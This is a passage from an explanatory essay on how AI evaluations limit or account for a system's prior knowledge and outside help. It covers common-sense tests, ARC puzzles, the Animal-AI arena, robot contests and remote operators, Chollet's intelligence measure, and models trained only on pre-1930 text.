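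Nothing in this formula refers to banks, knives or hospitals. It does favour agents that expect simple explanations to be right, which is a very general assumption about the world. Legg and Hutter also allow for a version that measures how long a program has to be when background material, such as Wikipedia, is already available. Environments that resemble the world described in Wikipedia then take fewer bits to describe and count for more, which should help an agent that already knows about that world.

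No one can run the test exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure of complexity. An earlier set of abstract sequence puzzles, the C-Test, uses such a measure, and researchers have given the C-Test to people with sensible results.

In universal intelligence, the agent can begin in ignorance because it learns from its observations and rewards during the test. This leaves a gap in the argument for prior access, since a system could in principle pick up common sense the same way if the test were long enough and its world rich enough. But if Turing was right about the work involved, the test would have to include something like a childhood, which is impossible when a system has only a few seconds to answer the question about the bank teller.

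Latapie's proposal is closer to current practice. It concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract puzzles by François Chollet, who listed the basic knowledge a solver may assume. Latapie would restrict AI systems to that knowledge and keep them from seeing ARC's training and test problems during development. Otherwise, a system may succeed by remembering examples, and its score will not show whether it can reason through new problems.

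Latapie defines common sense as the ability to learn and adapt in an unfamiliar situation, starting from minimal knowledge. Levesque and Davis use the term to mean a large store of knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference. A system limited to ARC's assumed knowledge could be very good at learning new rules but lack the knowledge of what a bank is.

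Some of Latapie's own examples suggest that even this kind of common sense depends on some prior knowledge or instinct. A driver can recognise a stop sign partly hidden by leaves only if they already know what stop signs look like. Latapie also cites animals as proof that common sense can arise through basic interaction with an environment, but describes their behaviour as partly innate, so an animal that flees from predators by instinct does not start from nothing.

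The minimal-knowledge approach suits an evaluator who wants to know how efficiently a system learns, but not one who wants to know whether a household robot or a medical assistant understands everyday situations, because people will expect it to arrive with that understanding. A developer could also take a middle course and remove much of a system's factual knowledge while keeping the common sense needed to read the question. Results from the models that Cohen and colleagues trained on text without names suggest that this is possible.

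### How much common sense comes from text alone?

If a system has to learn common sense before the test, an evaluator needs to know whether reading is enough. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2022), Li, Kuncoro and colleagues tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, that is 280 times the storage Turing thought sufficient for his game. Gopher's developers had removed from its training text documents that overlapped significantly with the test questions.

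The researchers used four multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the sensible ending to a short story, PIQA the right way to do a household task, and Social IQa the best answer about how people feel or behave. WinoGrande has pronoun questions like Winograd's. The researchers ran each test twice, once normally and once showing the model only the possible answers.

| Test | Random guessing | Answers only | Question and answers |
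|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

Gopher scored 30 points above chance on PIQA, but it got all but about 7 of those points from the answer choices alone, without seeing the question. Li and colleagues conclude that scores on PIQA and HellaSwag overstate how much the model reasons about the situation. However, the answers-only score may include some common sense, since a model could reject an answer because it is absurd in any context. The result is less ambiguous on WinoGrande, where the answers alone barely helped and seeing the question added 20 points.

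A much smaller model, with 11 billion parameters, did better than Gopher on all four tests after training on six sets of common-sense questions. It scored 91.3% on WinoGrande, for example. This training is also a form of prior access, but it is unclear whether the model learned about the world or about the test.

Li and colleagues estimated that a model trained like Gopher would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of the four tests. They extended the trend from six models trained on the same text, so the estimate is weak evidence about later models trained differently. They also suggested adding images or physical experience.

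*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, published in April 2026, tested whether models use everyday knowledge when a sentence has two possible structures. In the English phrase "the nanny of the baby who was crying", either person could be crying, but most readers will think of the baby. If the phrase ends in "who was driving", they will think of the nanny. The study used Turkish sentences with a similar ambiguity. People had to choose a reading quickly, and plausibility strongly influenced them in the expected direction.

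For the Turkish and multilingual models, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to continuations that fitted one reading or the other. Plausibility had a weak or unstable effect, sometimes the reverse of the expected one. The result suggests that these models did not use world knowledge as readily as people do when reading, though a model might still give the right answer if asked directly who was crying.

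EWoK, introduced in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), is the broadest of these recent tests and covers 11 areas of everyday knowledge. Its design resembles that of the Winograd schemas. Each item has two slightly different contexts and two slightly different target sentences, and the model has to match a target with the context that makes it plausible. In an item about left and right, the contexts might be "The lamp is to the left of the bed" and "The lamp is to the right of the bed," and the model would have to choose the one that fits the target "The bed is to the right of the lamp."

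Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, gave 4,374 such items to 20 publicly downloadable language models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. All the models did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. The largest had only a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may do much better.

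The difference between the areas could mean that text teaches some kinds of common sense better than others. People often write about who helped or hurt whom, but they seldom explain what happens to a liquid when someone turns its container upside down. Davis noticed the same gap in chemistry textbooks, which describe experiments with test tubes and beakers without mentioning that the contents of an upside-down test tube will spill. The spatial questions may also simply have been harder, and EWoK's scores alone cannot show whether handling real objects would have helped.

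## What experience of the physical world does an embodied test have to allow?

An embodied ability is one that a system exercises through a body, real or simulated, that senses and acts. To pick up a cup, for example, a robot has to move its arm the right distance and grip firmly enough to hold the cup without crushing it. The right distance and grip depend on the arm, the fingers and the cup. Some robots learn them by practising in the real world or in a simulation. For others, engineers take the measurements and write them into the control software. In both cases, contact with the physical world comes before the test.

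A model that has only read about cups can take a written test on them, but a physical test also requires something that connects the model's decisions to the movements of a body. Anyone who tests embodied ability therefore has to allow some prior access to the physical world and decide how much.

### Three kinds of earlier experience

*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) reviews proposed tests of general intelligence, including making a cup of coffee. A robot could start this test with general physical experience from moving around, handling things and pouring liquids. It could also have task practice from making coffee in other kitchens, and site familiarity from having been in the test kitchen and learned which cupboard the mugs are in.

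| What the robot has done before | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Moved, gripped and poured, but never made coffee | It can work out a new task in a new place |
| Made coffee, but only in other kitchens | It can use a practised skill in a new place |
| Made coffee in the test kitchen | It can repeat a practised task in a familiar place |

These kinds of experience don't always come in this order. A cleaning robot may know a kitchen well without ever having made coffee. The strictest condition also isn't always the most useful. A factory robot may work at the same bench for years, so a test at an unfamiliar bench would understate how well it will do its job. But a household robot has to work in homes its makers have never seen, so a test in their own demonstration kitchen would overstate its ability.

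Psychologists who test animals have to make similar choices. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the eight-armed mazes that researchers use to study spatial memory in rats. The researchers assume that a rat can move and see, and that it wants food. They usually want to know what an animal does the first time it meets a type of maze, so they treat training on similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment. They also remove smells that could lead the rat to the food without it having to remember where it has been. Such smells are outside information, much like a web page that contains the answer.

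A rat or a child comes to a test with a lifetime of general physical experience. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) summarises the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of the first two years of life, when infants learn to reach, grasp, crawl and walk, to search for hidden objects and to use simple tools. At ten waking hours a day, two years come to about 7,300 hours of practice. Beyret and colleagues point out that nobody can assume an AI system has any comparable background. It may fail a memory test because it never learned to walk round a wall. Giving it general experience before the test makes a failure easier to interpret.

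### The Piaget-MacGyver Room

Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato proposed one way to decide what experience to allow in a chapter of *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2012). They imagined a room named after Piaget and MacGyver, a television hero who improvises tools from whatever is at hand. As McPherson summarises the proposal, the room contains a fixed set of ingredients that the agent knows before the test. The agent has general intelligence if and only if it can pass any test built from those ingredients.

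Suppose the ingredients include a magnet, a glass jar of water and a steel paper clip. The agent may already know all about them, including that a magnet attracts steel through glass. It then has to get the paper clip out of the jar without putting anything into the water or pouring the water out. An agent that uses the magnet to slide the clip up the inside of the glass has combined familiar facts to do something it may never have practised. The Room therefore allows earlier experience of the objects but keeps the task secret.

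Having to pass "any test" is a very strict requirement. Twenty ingredients give 1,048,575 possible selections of one or more objects, before anyone decides how to arrange them or what the agent should do with them, so an evaluator could only try a sample. An agent that fails 1% of all possible tests would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones. A single failure, however, would show that the agent does not meet the definition.

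McPherson objects that tests of this kind depend on human judges and produce only a pass or a fail, which makes it hard to compare agents or notice small improvements. An evaluator could deal with the pass-or-fail problem by reporting the share of sampled tests that each agent passes. McPherson also argues that success at a single task cannot show general intelligence. This is a good objection to the coffee test but a weaker one to the Room, where the agent has to pass every test.

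The fixed list of ingredients is a more serious weakness. If developers know the list, they can write a separate routine for each object, and the agent may be helpless when it meets anything else. Adams and colleagues wanted test environments to be open so that an agent could not rely on "a fixed library of objects, relations, and events". Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, also wanted to test how robots solve problems in open worlds. Their example is a person who has no lint remover and uses duct tape to clean the lint off their only suit.

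The duct tape solution still depends on knowing that the tape is sticky. If a robot in an open world doesn't think of it, the evaluator cannot tell whether the robot lacked ingenuity or had never come across duct tape. A fixed list of objects removes this doubt because the evaluator knows which ones the agent could study. The choice between the two depends on whether the evaluator cares more about interpreting a failure or seeing how the agent copes with the unfamiliar.

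### Hidden tests in a familiar arena

Animal-AI, which Beyret and colleagues released with a competition in 2019, comes close to a working version of the Room. The agent is a ball in a simulated, fenced arena. It can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It sees through one camera, senses its own speed and looks for food in the form of green and gold spheres. The arena can also contain ramps, transparent walls, tunnels, boxes the agent can push, and zones it should avoid.

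Entrants received the arena and its objects in advance and could train their agents on any arrangement of them. The organisers kept the 300 tests secret until the competition ended. The tests covered ten categories, such as remembering the arena's layout after the lights go out and understanding that food still exists when it is out of sight. The agents had plenty of experience of the arena and its physics, but not of the test arrangements.

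However, the organisers could not prevent all task practice. They had announced the ten categories, and the animal experiments that inspired the tests were already published, so an entrant could build imitations of well-known experiments and train on those. Keeping the tests secret stopped entrants from practising on the exact arrangements, but a good score could still come partly from practice on similar ones.

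Beyret and colleagues measured how far such practice carries over. They trained one agent on many versions of a maze with two rows and two columns. They trained another in arenas with increasing numbers of randomly placed walls, but no mazes. They then tested both agents on four types of maze and recorded how often each succeeded.

| Maze used in the test | Trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
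|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The agent trained on mazes led the agent with broader experience by 35 percentage points on the practised maze, but by only two points on the circular maze. An evaluator who used only 2 × 2 mazes would have greatly overestimated its advantage in navigation. But the agent with broader experience never overtook it, so the result doesn't show that general experience produces a better navigator. The comparison also used only the best agent from each type of training, and small differences between two agents could be due to chance.

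At the halfway point of the competition, the best AI entries scored around 40%, while people scored close to 100%. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best systems did significantly worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal models (which includes the tests in the dark) and numerosity (choosing between different sets of rewards). General experience of the arena was evidently not enough for AI systems to do well, at least with the learning methods of 2019.

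The organisers later published the tests, with three variants of each, making 900 tasks. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) used them to test newer learning agents in *The Animal-AI Environment*. Since anyone can now train on these tasks, a high score may reflect practice on the test. Beyret and colleagues had foreseen this and asked researchers who use the published tests to disclose how they trained their agents. They also warned that if two agents differ in both their learning method and their training arenas, a difference in their scores doesn't show which method is better.

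Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of the arena's tasks without extra training. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands to move or turn. It could also write down its reasoning. An earlier study had given the same 40 tasks to 59 children aged six to ten. The models could do this kind of task, but the children did better.

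The controls suggest one reason why reading about physics may not be enough. The arena rounds turns down to a multiple of six degrees, so a command to turn 45 degrees produces a turn of only 42. Momentum carries the agent further than the distance in a command, so "go 35" is enough to cross an arena 40 units wide. A player would soon notice both effects and allow for them. The models also saw nothing new while a sequence of commands was running, so they couldn't correct a movement in progress. Their low scores may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar controls. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than these three, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

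### Simulation as a form of confinement

A simulation such as Animal-AI gives the evaluator control over nearly everything that reaches the agent. No passerby can reveal where the food is, and the evaluator can repeat a test with every object in the same place. Simulated tests are also cheaper and safer than physical ones. Mecattaf and colleagues give these reasons, along with slow development, for testing language models in a virtual world before letting them control robots.

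The control applies only while the test runs. Developers who have a copy of the simulator can let their system practise in the test world beforehand, as often as they like. Physical sites are harder to copy, so a simulated test depends more on keeping the arrangements secret, as the Animal-AI organisers did.

A simulation can also leave out part of the ability that an evaluator wants to measure. In *Strong CogSci*, Lebiere, Bothell and colleagues (2015) proposed testing agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and build things. The agent would have a body and would have to learn what objects do and how the game's physics works, but it would not have to solve difficult problems of vision and movement first. They saw this as an advantage because they thought tests requiring sophisticated perception and mechanical skill reward improvements in those techniques at the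 expense of general knowledge and higher-level thinking.

Minecraft is a good way to test planning, but not to test whether a robot can pick up a wet glass. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a simulation. In Minecraft, a player can remove a tree's trunk and leave its branches in the air. An agent that had learned about trees only from the game would be dangerous with a chainsaw, because it wouldn't expect a real tree to fall when it cut through the trunk.

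To find out whether a simulation is a good substitute, an evaluator has to test the same systems in the simulation and on real hardware. Suppose three robots succeed at 80%, 70% and 60% of the simulated tasks but only 50%, 40% and 30% of the real ones. The simulated results rank the robots correctly, which is enough for a buyer who only wants the best of the three. But they overstate every robot's success rate by 30 percentage points, which could lead someone to use a robot that isn't safe.

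Some benchmarks use real hardware from the start. PhAIL, for example, measures how well models control an industrial robot arm. This avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but PhAIL covers only one task, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the same model would do on another.

### How robot contests draw the line

Robot contest organisers have to turn these distinctions into rules. The Robotic Construction Challenge, planned for a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in September 2026, is a clear example. Robot arms have to build a small bridge on a 30 by 50 centimetre workbench. In the first stage they build two piers, and in the second they lay a deck across a pair of piers that the organisers have built. In the last stage, the robot reads an instruction, picks the correct accessory and installs it in the right part of the bridge.

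The rules allow a lot of task practice. Teams receive building components, example tasks, a standard simulator and either a workbench or drawings of one, and they have a month to prepare. They also know the recommended wording of the last instruction, which is for the robot to install an accessory of a given type or colour on the left, in the centre or on the right, facing a particular way. The organisers withhold only the details, rearranging the components before every attempt and revealing the exact instruction and the choice of accessories only when the attempt begins.

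Under these rules, a pass shows that a robot can do a well-rehearsed job when the details change, but it isn't evidence that the robot could build something else. The skill also belongs partly to the team, because engineers can spend the month rewriting the robot's software. Adams and colleagues required a generally intelligent system to take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. A contest could test this by announcing a new kind of structure after the engineers had handed over their robots.

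The last stage also leaves room for luck. The robot must choose between the correct accessory and at least two wrong ones. With exactly two wrong ones, a robot that ignored the instruction and picked at random would be right a third of the time. Each team has two attempts and keeps the better score, so the robot's chance of picking the correct accessory at least once would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. It would still have to put the accessory in the right place, and more wrong accessories would reduce its chances.

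RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for household robots, puts more emphasis on unfamiliar surroundings. *RoboCup@Home Rules & Regulations* (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as a realistic home that is deliberately not standardised. The tests include doing laundry, picking up and placing objects, and serving in a restaurant. But the rules also provide for predefined rooms, locations and people's names, so the robots know the vocabulary in advance, even though the place is less predictable. Like the proposal to publish every word in a Winograd test beforehand, this prepares the system for the language of the test without giving it the answers.

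A contest can also set some tasks in familiar places and others in unfamiliar ones. The University of Bonn's *Bonn's Domestic Service Robots Defend Their Title* (2026) describes the RoboCup German Open, held in Cologne in March, where robots worked in a simulated apartment and delivered orders in a restaurant they didn't know. A robot that does well in the apartment but badly in the restaurant may depend on knowing the site, although the jobs in the two places also differ.

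In its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, DARPA, the US military's research agency, limited teams' familiarity with the route by giving them the route file only two hours before the start. That was long enough to study the route on a computer, but not to rehearse it. Teams could still spend many months preparing their vehicles for desert driving.

### The remote operator

A robot can have a hidden human operator in another room or another country. If the test is supposed to measure what the robot can do by itself, anything the operator contributes is outside information. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine shown to audiences in the late eighteenth century, had similar help from a skilled player hidden inside. Kurzweil and Kapor's wager on the Turing test addressed the same problem by excluding human beings from the computer's side.

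Operators can help a robot without steering it. A person watching the camera images could label an object the robot doesn't recognise, or choose between two plans for it to carry out. The Robotic Construction Challenge prohibits direct remote control, keyboard and mouse control, gesture commands and "hidden human labeling". Team members may touch the equipment only to activate an emergency stop, which protects people without telling the robot how to do its task.

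Even a short message can raise a robot's score. In the challenge's last stage, a robot earns six points for matching the instruction and six for selecting the correct object, and it loses five if a wrong accessory is still installed at the end. One word from an operator who can see the accessories could therefore change the score by 17 of the 100 available points, even if the robot does all the physical work. Measuring how long an operator was in control would miss this help almost completely.

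If a participant intervenes or operates the robot remotely, the judges end the attempt at once and may cancel some of the points. RoboCup@Home allows more human help. Its rulebook has a section on remote control, but it also explains how people can assist a robot, including by bypassing its speech recognition, and how that assistance is scored. A robot that mishears an instruction can then still show its other abilities. The result remains easy to interpret as long as the organisers record the help and reflect it in the score.

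Public demonstrations usually have no judges. A video of a robot folding shirts can look the same whether the robot is autonomous, remotely operated or a mixture of the two, so viewers need to know who or what made the decisions. Even if the company honestly says the robot was autonomous, viewers still need to know whether it had practised with those shirts and how many failed attempts the company left out.

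Remote control is legitimate before a test. Developers often teach robots by having people operate them and then training a model on the recorded movements. But an operator who guides the robot during the test is taking the test for it. The evaluator also needs to know about the earlier training, because a robot that learned from recordings made at the test site has had exposure to the site as well as practice at the task.

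### When the robot's model runs on a distant server

Many large AI models need more computing power than a robot can carry, so the robot sends its camera images to another computer, which runs the model and returns instructions. The Robotic Construction Challenge bans the internet during scoring but allows teams a separate computer on site. RoboCup@Home's rules also distinguish between on-site and online computing. An on-site computer and an online one may run the same model, but only the on-site one can keep working after the organisers disconnect the building from the internet.

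If the model runs on its developer's server, cutting the connection removes the system the evaluator wants to test. This applied to Mecattaf and colleagues' experiment, because the companies behind the three language models have not released their weights. The evaluator has to treat the server as part of the system and confine it together with the robot. The robot may contact the server, but the server may not search the web or get help from a person, and nobody may change the model between attempts unless the rules allow it.

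An allowlist can restrict the robot to that one server, but it can't ensure that a model is sending the commands. A command to move the robot's hand left looks the same whether a model or a person wrote it. Reaction times don't reliably distinguish the two either, because a model may pause to reason and a practised operator may respond quickly. To find out which is in control, the evaluator has to inspect the server, rely on the developer's records or take the developer's word.

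The test also gives information to the developer, because the camera images show the room, the objects and the task. If the developer keeps the images, it can train the next version of the model on a test that was supposed to be unfamiliar. An evaluator who plans to reuse the site should therefore agree with the developer on what happens to the images, or change the site.

A slow connection can also make a capable model look clumsy, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels ten centimetres during a delay of a fifth of a second. Animal-AI largely avoids this problem because its simulated world needs an input from the agent for each frame, whereas a real ball keeps rolling while the robot waits for the model's response. The delay belongs in the test if customers will use the robot over the same kind of connection, but it is a source of error if the evaluator wants to measure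 the model's own ability.

Running the model on a computer in the test room solves most of these problems. This is easiest with models whose weights anyone can download, which are the only kind that PhAIL has tested. For other models, the developer has to trust the evaluator with a copy of the weights or bring a machine that can run them, and the evaluator has to check that the machine has no other connection.

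## How can earlier learning be limited or accounted for?

Even a sealed test can be compromised if the model memorised its questions and answers in training.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the ARC puzzle tests, found a sign of such exposure while checking Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles are grids of coloured squares, which the model receives as numbers. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colours ARC uses for those numbers. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. Gemini had evidently seen similar puzzles, but this doesn't mean that it had seen the secret test puzzles.

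Limiting or accounting for earlier learning is harder than disconnecting a system from the network during an evaluation. An evaluator can either restrict what the system learns beforehand or let it learn freely and take this into account when interpreting the score.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and learning it took general ability. A chess program's skill, however, may come entirely from its programmers. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system as much skill as they like.

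Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalise from that experience. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | The value the evaluator places on the task |
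| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, with its situations, responses and feedback |
| p(C) | The probability of that curriculum; the sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty, or how much the solution differs from what training alone would suggest |
| P | Priors, the relevant information the system had before training |
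| E | Experience, the relevant new information it received during training |

Chollet measures GD, P and E by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that reaches skill θ, and let H(S) be its length in bits. (H is the quantity that Legg and Hutter call K.) H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is already available. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

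E = Σ [H(S | current system) − H(S | current system and new data)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | training solution and starting system) / H(S)

The sum in E runs over the steps of training. The "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Chollet describes GD in words as the share of S that this program and the starting system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. He must intend the formula, because he also says that GD is zero when the training solution already works in the test.

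Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, ω and θ are both 1, and two systems always learn to solve the task.

| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information at the start | 200 bits, so P = 0.2 | 700 bits, so P = 0.7 |
| Relevant information from training | 400 bits, so E = 0.4 | 100 bits, so E = 0.1 |
| Part of S left unexplained | 300 bits, so GD = 0.3 | 100 bits, so GD = 0.1 |
| Score | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |

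The two end up equally skilled, but the novice scores four times as high. The veteran's knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by increasing P and by reducing GD. If only half of the novice's possible curricula led to a solution, and all were equally likely, its score would halve to 0.25. Irrelevant knowledge makes almost no difference, so a system that knows the plot of every novel loses very little on a chess task.

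As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real system. Chollet presents the definition as a useful guide to designing tests and says other definitions may also be valid.

### A stated list of allowed knowledge

Since an evaluator can't measure P, Chollet proposed stating in advance what every test-taker may be assumed to know. The list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with. It has four parts:

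- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A test built on this list can't use words, arrows, cats or chess, because people have to learn about those. Psychologists haven't settled exactly what is innate, and Chollet expected the list to change as they learned more.

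In the original ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls and the goal. The designers exclude letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

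They also try to make the games different from one another. As a check, they look for a single program that solves two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined. If they find one, the games are probably too similar.

These rules limit what a puzzle requires, but they can't control what a system has learned beforehand. The Foundation describes how a developer could ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. It believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how few actions they need compared with people, which is a rough measure of E. A system that has practised on a million similar games therefore gets the same score as a newcomer who makes the same moves.

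Chollet already wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind is unsuitable for AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Read strictly, this condition excludes every large language model, the systems people now most want to test.

### Where the ARC tests stand

In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

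The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next, while an alternative setup also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the alternative one. The alternative brings in no outside information, so the test stays isolated, but models have to be compared in the same setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

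GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. In the alternative setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that the model has passed human level on this measure, but doesn't call this general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the invention of new ideas.

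The Foundation also runs a contest in which programs must work without the internet on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%. According to Faisal, the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It was built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. The contest rules barred internet access during the test but allowed a model that had already learned from a great deal of text.

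### Knowledge that nobody can list

An evaluator could try to write a puzzle that uses an idea the system has never encountered. *Towards a Litmus Test for Common Sense* (Latapie, 2025) formalizes this approach. The evaluator lists everything the system knows, then invents a rule that does not follow from that list or from the basic logic of the test environment. The system sees two or three examples of the rule and then has to apply it. If it succeeds, it must have formed a new concept, which Latapie regards as strong evidence of common sense.

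Latapie concedes that a complete list K is practically impossible to write for a model trained on most of what people have published, so nobody can guarantee that a given rule isn't on it. The paper suggests using ARC-style puzzles instead, because the published ones form a known set and an evaluator can check that a new rule isn't among them.

That check covers the published puzzles but not the millions of others a developer may have generated for training. The phrase "does not follow from K" is also unclear for a model that can write computer programs. Such a model can in principle express any rule that a puzzle could use, so every rule follows from K if the evaluator allows a long enough search. The proposal works better for a small system whose developer chose everything that went into it.

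### Training on very little

Developers can build such systems by restricting the training data. Cohen and colleagues did this by removing names from the text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of text. Its main tracks have allowed 10 million or 100 million words, and the larger amount is roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. With so little text, researchers can search all of it for anything that resembles the test.

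Earlier learning was even more limited for several ARC solvers. CompressARC, which won a 2025 ARC Prize paper award, learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network and searches for rules using hand-written routines based on core knowledge.

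| System | What it brought to the test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | No earlier training | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's model | ARC puzzles only | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written core knowledge | — | 13.33% |
| GPT-6.2 | Very broad training | 98.5% | 95.8% |

These results come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-6.2 and the rest is too large for the choice of puzzles to explain. Chollet's formula could still rank one of the small systems higher, because P is much smaller for them, but nobody can do the calculation. The scores do show that a system can solve a fair number of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any knowledge from the internet.

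Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Such a model inherits no knowledge from an earlier one, but it may still have been trained on many generated puzzles.

### Training only on old text

A developer can also restrict training text by date. Suppose a model was trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. An evaluator could describe the physics experiments of the following years and see whether the model works out that a uranium nucleus can split, which scientists discovered in 1938. If it did, it couldn't be recalling the answer from training unless the data had accidentally included later text.

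*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several models of this kind: TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and Talkie. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. That is about two thousand times BabyLM's larger allowance, so training text can be limited by date without greatly limiting its amount.

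Almost all of Talkie's text began on paper, so software had to convert the scanned pages into characters. Modern AI systems do this well, but they sometimes fill in words from their own knowledge and could put a fact from 2020 into a newspaper from 1920. To keep later knowledge out, Talkie's developers used older character-recognition software.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how to check whether later information has leaked into a model's training text. Its researchers collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025 and tested TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913, along with similar models. They measured how surprising a description of each event with its year was to each model. They also asked the models to explain events and date them. The earlier events test a model's knowledge of history, and a correct answer about an event after its cutoff suggests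 a leak. The descriptions became more surprising around each model's cutoff date and remained so for later events, as expected if most later knowledge is absent.

This check can miss a leak that doesn't involve a famous event. A modern introduction to an old physics book might explain relativity without mentioning anything on the researchers' list. Anyone testing whether a model can rediscover a theory would also need to search the training text for that theory.

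A more serious difficulty is that these models are weak by current standards. However, on *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the version of Talkie without chat training did best in every category when models were compared by the probabilities they gave to different answers. Some modern models did worse than random guessing because they gave modern wording a higher probability than the authentic answer.

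The results changed when the models had to write their own answers. On knowledge questions, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The restriction to old text may not be the main reason for this gap, because Qwen2.5 7B, a modern model about half Talkie's size, scored only 25.5.

Neither study tested whether a model could make a discovery. If Talkie failed to work out nuclear fission, that would be weak evidence about whether AI systems can make discoveries, because a model this small might not follow the argument even if it were given the answer. A fair test would need a much larger model, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1930 to train one well.

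### Dating what a model knows

Most evaluators have to test models that others have trained on modern text. They can't restrict the training, but they can estimate what it included. The simplest way is to use the model's knowledge cutoff and ask only about events after that date.

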